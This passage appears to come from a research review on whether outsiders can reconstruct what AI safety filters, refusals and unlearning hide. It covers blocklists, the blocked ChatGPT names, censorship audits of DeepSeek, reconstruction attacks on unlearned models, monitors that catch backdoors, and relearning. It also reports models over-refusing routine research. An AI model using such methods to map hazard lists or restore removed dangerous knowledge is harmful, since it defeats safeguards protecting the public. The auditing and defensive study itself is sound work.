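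The blocklist flagged 34.5 million of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training collection, or 8.42%. If the 11% figure holds for all the flagged documents, about 3.9 million of them were on target and more than 30 million were not.

Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. If *T* means that a document is on target and *F* means that the filter flags it, then

P(*T* | *F*) / P(*T*) = P(*F* | *T*) / P(*F*) = recall / share of documents flagged.

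The blocklist's likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.0842, or about 11.6. One flag therefore multiplies the odds that a page is on target by nearly 12, but this only raises the probability from about 1% to about 11%.

A narrower filter does better on this measure. O'Brien and colleagues also made a version in which the classifier reviewed everything the blocklist had flagged, using the threshold of 0.5. It removed only 0.94% of the main collection. If, for illustration, it caught half of the on-target documents, the ratio would be 0.5 / 0.0094, or about 53, and a removed document would have about an even chance of being on target.

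| | Blocklist alone | Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents flagged | 8.42% | 0.94% |
| Number of documents flagged | 34.5 million | 3.9 million |
| Random documents tested per flag | 12 | 106 |
| Recall | 98% (measured on papers) | 50% (assumed) |
| Chance that a flagged page is on target | about 11% | about 52% |

The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed recall. An outsider would learn less from a narrow-filter flag than from a blocklist flag only if the narrow filter missed more than about 89% of its target. But someone testing documents at random would have to try about 106 to get one flag from the narrow filter, compared with 12 for the blocklist. The narrow filter therefore reveals most to people who already have good candidates to test.

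These are rough estimates. The 11% figure depends on a language model's judgement and on the sampled pages being typical of the rest. "On target" means only that a document resembles the papers in the WMDP biology forget set, which cover proxies for hazardous knowledge. Even a correctly flagged document belongs to a branch of biology that many people study for good reasons.

A flag also doesn't show which terms triggered it. Any two of the 6,178 terms are enough to trigger one, and there are about 19 million possible pairs. Experts chose the papers that the terms came from, but a language model extracted the terms and decided whether each was relevant to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term if on-target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, so more than half of its uses could be in ordinary biology. Much of the random sample of 100 terms they printed is everyday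 laboratory vocabulary.

### Breadth as cover

A filter that catches too much therefore makes its real targets somewhat harder to identify, usually by accident. Clayton considered how BT could do this on purpose. If BT had diverted traffic for whole blocks of 256 addresses, an outsider testing the block in Clayton's experiment would have had 256 suspect addresses instead of 17. BT would have had to process more traffic but would not have blocked any more pages, because the later stage still checked each request against the exact list. Clayton also discussed making the diversion unpredictable, so that an outsider would need longer to be sure of the results, but thought it "rather perverse" to defend a blocking system by making it fail some of the time.

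Overly broad filtering affects users more directly in live conversations than in training data. A developer who removes too much training data does not turn any user away, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no clear loss in their models' unrelated abilities. When a classifier screens live conversations, each false alarm denies someone an answer to a reasonable question. Companies have good reason to keep reducing false alarms, and as they do, outsiders can infer more about the classifier's targets from each remaining block.

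Refusing thousands of harmless questions to blur the boundary would be hard to justify, particularly because the blurring hides less as an outsider collects more examples. One flagged page tells an outsider very little, but a thousand would leave no doubt about the field if nearly all of them concerned viruses and hardly any concerned geography. Broad filtering conceals particular topics and documents much better than it conceals the field.

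### The lists behind deployed AI classifiers

No public work appears to have recovered the list of hazardous knowledge behind a deployed AI classifier. Perhaps the closest is *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), which built substitutes that copy the decisions of the safeguards on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. A good copy would reproduce the boundary between what is blocked and what is allowed, but anyone using it would still have to work out which topics were on the developer's list.

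The lack of a public result is fairly weak evidence that the lists are safe. A researcher who recovered a list might not publish it, for the same reasons Esvelt and the SecureDNA team give for keeping hazard databases secret. Someone with worse motives would have no reason to announce it.

It would also be hard to know whether an attempt to reconstruct the topics behind a classifier had succeeded. Dolan-Gavitt could check each word against its hash, and Rando and colleagues could eventually compare their reconstruction with a plain copy of the concepts. No comparable check exists for a classifier's topics unless the developer chooses to confirm them.

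## How much refusals and blocked answers reveal

For at least one chatbot, researchers can check their reconstruction of the refused topics, because its developers have published the topics they trained it to refuse. Researchers who study classifiers don't have this advantage.

### Errors, refusals and omissions

A chatbot can withhold information in three ways. A filter outside the model can block the request or the answer, which leaves the user with an error message or a blank reply. The model can decline in its own words, because its developer trained it to. Or it can answer but leave something out without mentioning the omission.

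Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, studied 156,486 answers about political figures from 14 models in up to six languages. About 3.3% were refusals, which included errors, canned messages and refusals the model wrote itself. They recognised canned messages by wording that recurred for many different people. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, while two Russian models and occasionally a Chinese one sent canned messages. Every model wrote some refusals of its own. Errors and canned messages suggest a rule outside the model, so the form of a refusal gives some idea of which safeguard caused it.

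Omissions are harder to establish because someone has to decide what a full answer would contain. Noels and colleagues expected an answer to include any major accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. This measures how far a model departs from the majority, and most of the models were Western. Models that wrote shorter answers also tended to omit more.

When a query fails, it can be hard to tell whether the software broke or the answer was blocked. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), a study of how models answer different groups of people, 95 of 37,500 queries failed. The researchers first blamed their own software and rebuilt it to retry failed queries, but the errors continued. About 70% of them concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which is far too many for chance but does not prove that anyone meant to block the topic.

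### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Within days, people sharing results on social media had found five more names that had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a hard-coded filter on the chatbot's output. With this kind of filter, anyone who types a blocked name learns from the error that it is on the list, so users could find entries by guessing, without technical skill.

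The reasons for the blocks were harder to work out. One of the names belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. Another belonged to Jonathan Turley, a law professor who had publicly complained that ChatGPT made up claims about him. Ars Technica inferred that OpenAI had probably blocked the other names because of similar complaints.

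The explanation is plausible but does not fit every case. Turley told 404 Media, for its article *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, that he had never sued OpenAI or heard from the company. Ars Technica tested the name of a man who had sued, and ChatGPT answered normally. 404 Media found no obvious reason for the block on Jonathan Zittrain, another law professor. Conspiracy theorists on Reddit decided that "David Mayer" was a member of the Rothschild banking family, but OpenAI then said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The public had therefore identified six entries with near certainty and found a likely reason for some of them, but some people had also invented a reason for a block that was an error.

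The block did not affect OpenAI's API, the service through which programmers use its models, as Willison (2024) also noted in a blog post. This showed that the filter was part of the chat application and that the underlying models could still write the names, but not that they had reliable information about the people. If the usual explanation is right, OpenAI blocked the names because ChatGPT had been getting facts about these people wrong, so a user who took the error message as a sign of suppressed truth was mistaken.

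### Refusal discovery

A model that has learned to refuse contains no list of names to guess, so an outsider has to use its behaviour to infer which topics it refuses. Rager and colleagues call the task of finding all these topics "refusal discovery". They intend it for auditors who want to know what a model avoids but have no access to its training data.

One method for finding the topics a model refuses to discuss repeatedly gets the model to name subjects it might avoid, then checks whether it refuses them. The method was tested on Tulu-3-8B, a small model whose published training data cover 36 topics it should refuse. The paper's abstract says the method found 31 of them, but the results section gives a recall of 0.83, or 30 topics, and the breakdown by category also adds up to 30. Simply asking the model what it would not discuss found 28 topics, a recall of 0.77, and took fewer queries.

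The one-topic discrepancy matters less than how well simply asking worked. Both approaches found all 16 topics in the harm-related categories, such as malicious uses, misinformation and privacy. The topics they missed were all harmless, including requests about style and length, users sharing a dream, and questions that nobody can answer. Rager and colleagues point out that these refusals depend on how a user phrases a request, so the topic looks neutral on its own.

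Tulu may be an easy case. When Rager and colleagues tested a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, simply asking it did not uncover its political restrictions, but their method did. They had no official list of these restrictions, so they checked their results against published accounts of Chinese censorship. The Tulu result also concerns broad headings, so it does not show how many specific entries under a heading an outsider could find. A method can also add topics that were never on the list without lowering its recall.

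A model can refuse topics that the company deploying it did not intend to block. The supposedly uncensored model in which Rager and colleagues found political refusals was a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the company Perplexity had retrained. The full version discussed politically sensitive topics freely, but one compressed to run at lower cost refused ten groups of them. Perplexity was using the compressed version in its public service and has since fixed the problem. Until then, anyone mapping the service's refusals would have concluded that Perplexity had chosen to block those topics, when it had tried to remove the restrictions.

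### Political censorship in DeepSeek and other chatbots

Researchers have measured political censorship in much more detail than refusals about weapons, partly because they can safely publish the questions. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of material censored in China. Only 12 topics (1.9%) drew no answer, with four returning an error and eight a blank reply. On another 72 (11.1%), the answer contained none of the topic's key words, although the reasoning displayed before it contained at least one. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics.

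Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, report far more refusals. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, the Chinese model BaiChuan 60%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o never. The DeepSeek figures differ largely because Pan and Xu counted messages declining to answer, while Qiu and colleagues' 1.9% covers only errors and blank replies. The two teams also asked different questions.

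| Study of DeepSeek | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Errors and blank replies | 1.9% of topics |
| Qiu and colleagues | Answers with none of the topic's key words | 11.1% of topics |
| Pan and Xu | Refusal messages and missing replies | about 36% of answers |
| Pan and Xu | Completely inaccurate answers | about 22% of answers |

An outright block is the clearest of these signals, but it identifies only a topic. In Qiu and colleagues' audit, omissions were six times as common as blocks and gave some idea of which side of a topic was sensitive. The researchers had another DeepSeek model write answers from the same reasoning, and found that DeepSeek-R1's own answers more often left out words such as "transparency" and "oversight". Omissions are weaker evidence about any single topic, since an answer can discuss a subject without using its key words.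 The comparison is also possible only if the developer lets users see the model's reasoning.

An outsider who can't see a model's reasoning has to know what a full answer would contain to notice that something is missing. One Chinese model told Pan and Xu that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist. Readers who have heard of Liu will spot the falsehood, but others may believe it. Similarly, the people best placed to notice an omission about a hazardous subject would already have the missing knowledge.

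Counting only refusals can miss most of the censorship. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 questions that DeepSeek-R1 censored and three other models did not treat as harmful. DeepSeek-R1 openly refused 2.7% of them and answered the other 97.3% with a stock response favourable to China. Because the researchers selected questions that triggered censorship, these percentages show how the model censors, not how often it does so.

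Naseh and colleagues also examined an older set of 1,156 questions that others had used to study Chinese censorship. An OpenAI model refused about 83% of these too, mainly because many asked for something harmful. A refusal that every company's model would give reveals very little about any one company, so a refusal is more informative when only one model gives it.

Comparing a model's responses to very similar requests can even reveal the reasoning behind a restriction. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in whether the events took place in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. The Chinese models refused more often when the setting was China. In a separate experiment, they reacted more strongly to requests that would help people organise than to criticism of the government, even when the aim was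 a peaceful pro-government rally. Earlier research found a similar priority in the censorship of Chinese social media.

A list of refused topics would not have shown this pattern, but Liu and colleagues could not tell whether it came from regulation, training data or the developers' own choices. They also found that the models refused some criticism that posed little risk of organised action, and that the models more often changed the subject instead of refusing when responding in Chinese. The researchers conclude that refusal rates are an incomplete measure of political control.

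### Refusals about hazardous subjects

Models from different developers behave more alike on hazardous subjects than on politics. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that every model it tested refused more often in sensitive fields such as biological risks, chemical safety and cybersecurity. The companies already publish these categories, so an outsider who inferred them from refusals would learn nothing new.

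The most detailed measurements in biology come from Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 sets of three requests about designing proteins. Within each set the task stays the same, but the biological target is harmless, borderline or of high concern. Across 19 models, refusal rates ran from almost nothing to about 95%. (The abstract gives a range of 0.1% to 94.6% and the results section 0.6% to 94.9%.)

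The researchers sorted the targets using public sources, including a US government list of regulated pathogens and toxins. Refusals that follow that sorting therefore show mainly that the model's restrictions match published information. The test cannot show whether a developer has added anything not on the public lists, which is the information advocates of secrecy would most want to protect.

To measure how well refusals separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, Weidener and colleagues use a statistic called Youden's *J*:

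*J* = refusal rate for high-concern targets − refusal rate for harmless targets.

If *J* is zero, a refusal carries no information about which kind of target the request concerned. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all requests, so its *J* could be no higher than about 0.15, even if every request it answered concerned a harmless target. As with classifiers, better calibration makes each refusal more informative to outsiders. That seems a small risk while the refusals mostly match official lists, but it would grow if developers added targets that aren't on those lists.

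Much of what looks like a model's judgement may come from a filter around it. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals they got from Anthropic's models cited safety policy, and they think a small set of stock messages from the company's outer layer explains this. A stock message reveals little more than whether a request was refused. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call an error from a safety filter "a maximally bare refusal" and report that 2% of harmful requests to 16 models ended in one. When models did explain their refusals, most gave ethical reasons. An explanation offers more detail, but the model generates it like any other text, so it may not match the rule that caused the refusal.

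Refusals can also be misleading. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that they depend more on the wording of a request than on the underlying biology, and that they often block routine research. Someone who collected refusals would therefore learn more about which words trigger them than about which biology is dangerous.

Warnings may be a better guide than refusals to which compounds are risky. In *ChemGuard-MS* (2026), 22 models identified chemical compounds and mentioned legal restrictions in 64.9% of answers about compounds with a risk of misuse, compared with 5.5% for the others, a ratio of about 12. When asked for practical help instead, the models refused 22.1% of the time for the risky compounds and 6.1% for the others, a ratio of less than 4. But the law is public, so mentioning it doesn't reveal a developer's secret.

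Such warnings can reflect what the public has written about a subject, even if no developer put it on a target list. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models about 400 books, half of which had drawn formal complaints in American schools or libraries. The models refused only 30 of 40,800 requests, but warned about content 8 to 15 percentage points more often for the challenged books. Yu and colleagues argue that the models had already learned which books were controversial from news reports and library records.

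### Partial answers in place of refusals

Plain refusals may reveal less as developers train models to give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. OpenAI had trained earlier models to respond according to whether a request sounded malicious, so two requests for the same information could get opposite treatment. The newer training focuses on whether the answer is safe. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without the practical details, or decline and suggest something safer.

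During training, each answer earns a reward

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is how helpful it is and *s* is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a delicate question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a general overview 0.6 and 1, and a curt refusal 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the overview. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, this made answers safer when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and made the models more helpful overall.

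When a model discusses a sensitive topic in general terms instead of refusing, someone trying to map the target list no longer sees the whole topic marked by a refusal. But a reader who knows the subject well may notice where the details stop, which may show more precisely what the developer is worried about. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often gave partial answers about high-concern targets, which a simple count of refusals would miss. Their benchmark does not establish whether experts could infer specific target-list entries from those answers.

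### Whether a model that refuses has the knowledge

A model may refuse a question whether or not it knows the answer. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) distinguishes between a model declining because it is unable to help and declining because its developer decided that it should not. Some of the refusals that Noels and colleagues counted were only statements that the model did not recognise the person. Tulu's developers trained it to decline questions that nobody can answer, so it had no knowledge to withhold in those cases.

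A model can be trained to refuse questions about a topic it knows nothing about. If a developer filtered a subject out of the training data and also taught the model to decline questions about it, a user would see the same refusal as from a model trained on that subject.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that Chinese models which usually gave false accounts of censored events occasionally described them correctly. These correct answers showed that the models had the knowledge, whereas refusals alone would have left that uncertain.

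## How much a model reveals when compared with its version before unlearning

A refusal from one version of a model often leaves it unclear whether the model has the knowledge. Someone who has the versions from before and after unlearning can compare them and may learn things they couldn't learn from either one alone.

Suppose five numbers average 10. Somebody deletes one, and the remaining four average 9. The five added up to 50 and the four add up to 36, so the deleted number was 14. You need both averages to work this out. Database researchers call this kind of comparison a differencing attack.

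This works only if the averages are exact and little else has changed. If two numbers had been deleted and the other three averaged 9, an outsider could tell only that the deleted pair added up to 23. If the averages were rounded to whole numbers, the single deleted number could be anything from 9.5 to 18.5. With 1,000 numbers instead of five, the same rounding would make the estimate uncertain by almost 1,000 in either direction.

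Comparing two versions of a language model is messier than comparing two averages. A model may have billions of parameters, and each text slightly changes many of them. Retraining adds randomness, which blurs the comparison much as rounding does, and a developer who removes hazardous knowledge usually targets thousands of documents at once. Some unlearning methods do not try to produce the model that would have existed without those documents. RMU, for example, scrambles the model's activations on the forget set, so the difference between the two versions reflects the scrambling as well as the texts.

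### Deleted records and deleted pictures

Privacy researchers studied this problem first, because some laws give people the right to have their personal data deleted. An early paper on unlearning, *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020), tested whether an attacker could still extract deleted data from an image classifier. It assumed that the attacker had the current model but no earlier version. This assumption is reasonable for a model that stays on a company's servers, but anyone may have kept an old copy of an open-weight model.

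Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed how much an old copy can matter, even for very simple models. They studied linear regression, which makes a prediction by adding up a record's features with a weight on each. When they had only one such model, a standard attack did little better than guessing at whether a given record was in the training data. When they had the weights from before and after a deletion, they could reconstruct the deleted record almost perfectly. The algebra resembles the example with the averages:

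*C*(*β*⁺ − *β*⁻) = *αx*

Here *x* is the deleted record, *β*⁺ and *β*⁻ are the weights before and after the deletion, *C* describes how the features vary together, and *α* is a single number. Once adjusted by *C*, the change in the weights is a scaled copy of the deleted record. Bertran and colleagues estimated *C* from similar public data, without using any training data. They deleted one record at a time, which is the easiest case.

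In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the idea, which they called unlearning inversion, to neural networks that sort photographs into classes such as dogs and ships. They considered two kinds of outsider. A company that hosts the model for its developer can see the parameters of both versions and might try to recover the deleted picture. An ordinary user can only query the two versions and might try to work out which class the deleted pictures belonged to.

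The researchers could recover a picture well when they had deleted only that one and used an approximate method, which adjusts the finished model. When they instead retrained the model without the picture, they could not recover it clearly, except in some tests with training sets of 16 pictures or fewer. When they deleted 128 pictures at once, only some of the recovered images were recognisable.

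Identifying the class of the removed pictures was easier. For each of ten classes in turn, Hu and colleagues removed all the pictures and tried to identify the class. They were right all ten times after approximate unlearning and nine times after retraining. When they removed only a tenth of a class, about five pictures, they were right nine times after approximate unlearning but only three times after retraining. Guessing would be right about once in ten tries.

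The researchers also tried to defend against the attack by obscuring the difference between the two versions, and concluded that this reduces accuracy too much. Their averaged results for one defence look better than that conclusion suggests. Training the unlearned model on 100 additional pictures could blur the recovered images enough to meet their own threshold, and the model became more accurate.

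Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, argue that an attacker will rarely have both versions, since developers usually take the old one offline. They therefore tried to identify forgotten classes from the unlearned model alone, using small image classifiers with ten classes each. With the model's parameters but no training data, they correctly labelled about 98% of classes as forgotten or not when the developer had removed one class, and about 90% when it had removed three. With queries alone, the figures were about 77% and 75%. (When they had the parameters and a little of the training data, they averaged between 85% and 96%, depending on the technique.)

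Zheng and colleagues compare these results with a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time, but that baseline seems too low. Always answering "not forgotten" identifies no missing classes, yet it is right for 90% of classes if one in ten is missing and 70% if three are. Compared with that answer, access to the parameters still helped a good deal, but the query-only results were worse when one class was missing and only slightly better when three were.

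All these classifiers also had a short list of possible answers, so an outsider who wants to know which of ten classes is missing can check each one. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a language model might have known.

### Deleted text in language models

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B. They trained each model further on a collection of texts, then trained a second copy of the starting model on the same collection with a tenth of the texts deleted. The second version had never seen the deleted texts, which is as thorough as unlearning can be. They then supplied the first half of each deleted sentence and counted how often they could recover the second half word for word.

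| Version used | News, Phi-1.5 | News, Llama2-7B | Biology, Phi-1.5 | Biology, Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After deletion only | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Before deletion only | 10.1% | 38.4% | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| Both together | 22.4% | 43.8% | 19.2% | 7.5% |

The version after unlearning revealed almost nothing by itself. Using both versions more than doubled what Wu and colleagues could recover from Phi-1.5, but for Llama2-7B most of the leak came from the earlier version alone. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated text during retraining reduced the leak only slightly, so a developer cannot rely on other changes to hide a deletion.

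Wu and colleagues label the biology test "WMDP", but its sentences came from general biology papers in the benchmark's retain set, not from its hazardous material. A more important limitation is that they assumed an outsider who already has half of every deleted sentence. This could be realistic for medical records, where the outsider may know a patient's name and date of birth and want the diagnosis. It is much less realistic for a target list, because someone with half of each document would already know what the developer had removed.

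### Watching the change in a model's weights

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) is the most relevant study of models that have unlearned hazardous knowledge, and its purpose was defensive. People have published thousands of altered copies of popular open-weight models, usually without the data they used to alter them. Zhong and Raghunathan wanted to help auditors find out what these changes did, and to help operators notice when a conversation touches on them.

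They start from the weight difference:

Δ*W* = *W*(new) − *W*(old)

Language models work largely by multiplying activations by weights. If Δ*W* is the difference between a layer's new and old weights, and the layer receives the activations *a*, then Δ*W* · *a* is the resulting change in its output. A standard mathematical technique can split Δ*W* into separate directions and rank them by how strongly they affect the output. Zhong and Raghunathan found that the strongest directions tend to correspond to what the training changed. For example, if a developer had trained a model to forget croissants, a question about croissants might produce unusually strong activation along one of those directions.

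Their monitor learns the normal range of these readings from ordinary conversations and flags anything outside it. It needs no examples of the erased topic. They tried it on three unlearned models:

- **A model that had unlearned Harry Potter.** The monitor flagged 91% of conversations about the erased topic.
- **A "circuit breaker" model,** which lapses into nonsense when asked for something harmful. The monitor flagged 95.42%.
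- **Zephyr-7B after RMU,** the model from which Li and colleagues removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The monitor flagged 36.21%.

False alarms affected less than 2% of ordinary conversations in each case. Detection was lowest for the RMU model, the only one of the three built specifically to lose specialist hazardous knowledge. Its false alarm rate was 0.74%, so if one conversation in 1,000 concerned an erased topic, about 95% of the flags would be false. Someone who did not already know the topic would have to find it among them.

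Zhong and Raghunathan also partly restored some of the suppressed knowledge, which is further evidence that unlearning can hide knowledge without erasing it.

Auditors can use this method to find backdoors, hidden phrases that make a model drop its safeguards. The monitor caught at least 93% of attempts to use them in eight of nine set-ups and 67% in the ninth, with false alarms below 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three widely used models and found seemingly undocumented training priorities, including emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A follow-up test supported the finding about emoji. Qwen, which had the most emoji-related directions, used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models.

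An auditor could use the same comparison to catch unintended damage, such as RMU's loss of introductory virology, before users do. However, finding no damage would not prove that nothing else had changed. Politics made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sampled training data for OLMo, one of the three models, yet none of the directions that Zhong and Raghunathan examined in OLMo concerned politics. They suggest that data on a subject may not be enough to change how a model behaves.

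### Recognising a topic and listing topics

*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) distinguishes deletion inference, where an outsider with a pair of models recognises a deleted example on seeing it, from deletion reconstruction, where the outsider rebuilds the example from the models. A similar distinction applies to topics. If you suspect that a developer removed croissants, you can ask both versions about croissants and compare the answers, but without a suspicion you have to search through everything the model might once have known.

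Zhong and Raghunathan came closest to an open search on unlearned models. They ran a mix of real and AI-generated conversations through each model and looked at the transcripts with the most extreme readings. This method can find a topic only if the sample includes it. The sample would probably never include an obscure entry on a target list, the kind that advocates of secrecy most want to protect.

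The search worked well for Harry Potter. The word "Hogwarts" appeared in 72 of the extreme transcripts for the model that had unlearned the books, and in no more than four for any of the other five models. For the RMU model, "virus" appeared in 30 transcripts, compared with between 7 and 18 for the others. But "cooking" appeared in 79 of its transcripts and "baking" in 44, so someone who knew only these counts might have concluded that its developers were trying to remove knowledge of cooking.

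Zhong and Raghunathan knew what the models had unlearned when they looked for these words, and they warn that the counts are noisy and not strictly comparable between models. Reading the transcripts would help, since the RMU model answers some questions about erased subjects with strings of nonsense. But anyone who asks about the right subject can see the nonsense without the earlier version.

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) give better evidence, in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, that outsiders can discover a topic without knowing anything about it beforehand. They trained a small language model on Reddit comments, and another on the same comments plus messages from an ice hockey newsgroup, which added about 1% to the text. They then searched for phrases to which the two models gave very different probabilities, without using any information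 about the added messages. The phrases they found included "Minnesota North Stars playoff" and "National Hockey League champions". The researchers point out that the same comparison works for a deletion, except that the older model is then the one that has seen the extra text.

In these experiments, the search revealed the subject of the missing messages much better than it revealed what they said. At least two of the top five phrases from one model, including "covering yourself basically means", had nothing to do with hockey. In a similar experiment with messages about the Middle East, the search produced "Arab governments invaded Turkey", a phrase that appears in none of them.

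The test conditions also favored the search. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues chose subjects that were uncommon in the Reddit comments, and the two sets of training data differed by a single subject. A filter for hazardous knowledge would remove material from several fields, much of it close to ordinary science that the developer keeps. The search needed the probabilities that both models assigned to possible next words. The researchers found that returning only some of these probabilities made the search less effective without making the model less useful, but this protects only models that stay on the developer's servers.

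More recent studies have revealed a good deal about what developers add to a model. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) compares each model's outputs with those of the original, and reports recovering facts that researchers had planted during further training, without knowing the subject in advance. It even recovered a fictional character that the researchers had not meant to include, which came from the AI model they used to write the training texts. *Diff Mining* (2026) also compares the outputs of two versions, and ranks words by how much they seem to matter to what the newer one has learned.

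Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the parameters of both versions of a model to pick out public documents that resemble the hidden training data. A news-sorting model trained on these documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the benchmark they aimed to match. The method finds good substitutes, which is different from identifying the documents the developer used.

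These three studies are about added knowledge, and it isn't clear how far they apply to unlearning. A model tends to repeat a newly learned fact, which gives an outsider something to find, but after losing a fact it may produce a vague answer, a wrong answer or nonsense, none of which identifies what is missing.

### Models trained separately on filtered and unfiltered data

A model trained on filtered data has no earlier version to compare it with, so an outsider would need a second model trained on unfiltered data. The filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues form such a pair, with the same architecture, 6.9 billion parameters each and the same amount of training text.

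Simply subtracting one model's parameters from the other's would probably reveal little. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) reports that a model and a further-trained copy of it have very similar parameters, while two models pretrained separately do not. Models with parameters partway between those of the separately pretrained pair failed at basic language tasks, which suggests that separately pretrained models organise knowledge differently.

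For the final stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents they removed with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. Their filtered model has therefore seen more of some harmless science than their unfiltered one, and a comparison of the two would pick up the replacements as well as the removals.

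Comparing the models' behavior instead of their parameters avoids the first problem. The second hockey model was trained from scratch, and the comparison still revealed the subject. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did get a stronger signal from planted sentences when they trained the existing model further than when they retrained from scratch. Their models were also tiny by current standards.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. The models predict how changes to a protein affect it, and each is scored by how closely its ranking matches laboratory measurements (a perfect match scores 1). After both had the same further training, the unfiltered model was ahead by 0.063 on viral proteins and by only 0.010 on other proteins, a gap small enough to be chance. An outsider who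 saw these results could reasonably guess that the filter had targeted viruses. But the tests were already sorted into viral and non-viral proteins, so they could confirm a suspicion about a broad field but could not list what the filter had removed.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared separately built language models without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a tool to find patterns in one model's activations that have no counterpart in another's. With it they found a pattern linked to Chinese Communist Party positions in Qwen, one linked to American exceptionalism in Llama, and one that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text in an OpenAI model. Changing the strength of these patterns changed the models' answers in the expected way, so the links were not due to chance.

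Jiralerspong and Bricken built the tool for safety auditors, who may not know what to test a new model for. On artificial data with known answers, it found more of the real differences than older tools but also raised more false alarms. They think this is a good trade-off for auditors, who would rather check a false lead than miss a real problem. False leads would be a bigger problem for someone trying to reconstruct a target list, because only the developer could confirm which leads were right.

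Nobody appears to have published an attempt to recover a filter's target list by comparing a filtered language model with an unfiltered one. The hockey experiment gives some reason to think that the comparison would reveal a broad subject, but it is much less certain that it would reveal specific topics, particularly if the developer had kept a lot of closely related science. An auditor would want to make the same comparison to check whether a filter aimed at weapons had also reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary medicine, so a developer who withholds the unfiltered model to protect the list makes that check harder.

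## Whether removed knowledge can be recovered by further training

An attacker who cannot get an earlier version of a model may still try to restore the removed knowledge by training the later version further. Researchers call this recovery of unlearned knowledge "relearning". A target list might help the attacker choose training data if relearning is slow and takes the right data, but the attacker has little use for a list if relearning is easy.

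### Suppressed knowledge and knowledge a model never had

A model with suppressed knowledge still has it in its parameters but no longer shows it in ordinary use. A model that never learned the subject has nothing to restore. Both models may give the same wrong answers to a quiz, so their answers cannot show whether the knowledge was suppressed or never learned.

Further training can often recover removed knowledge. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn croissants, and someone then trains it on a few pages about gardening. If the model can then answer questions about croissants, the answers must have come from its parameters, because the pages did not contain them. Recovery after training on a few pages about croissants would be weaker evidence, since those pages might have taught the model some of the answers. But a few pages cannot teach a whole subject, so a fast and broad recovery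 would still suggest that the model had retained the knowledge.

A simple formula measures the recovery:

share recovered = (score after retraining − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

Suppose the original model scored 60% on a croissant quiz, the unlearned model 28%, and the retrained model 55%. Unlearning removed 32 points, and retraining restored 27 of them, or 84%.

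The unlearned model's gain from 28% to 55% could come from hidden knowledge, from what the retraining taught it, or from both. To measure each part, researchers need a control, which is a similar model that never saw a croissant recipe. Suppose the control also starts at 28% and reaches 33% after the same retraining. The retraining would then account for about 5 of the unlearned model's 27 points, and hidden knowledge would probably explain the other 22. If the control also reached 55%, the test would give no evidence of hidden knowledge.

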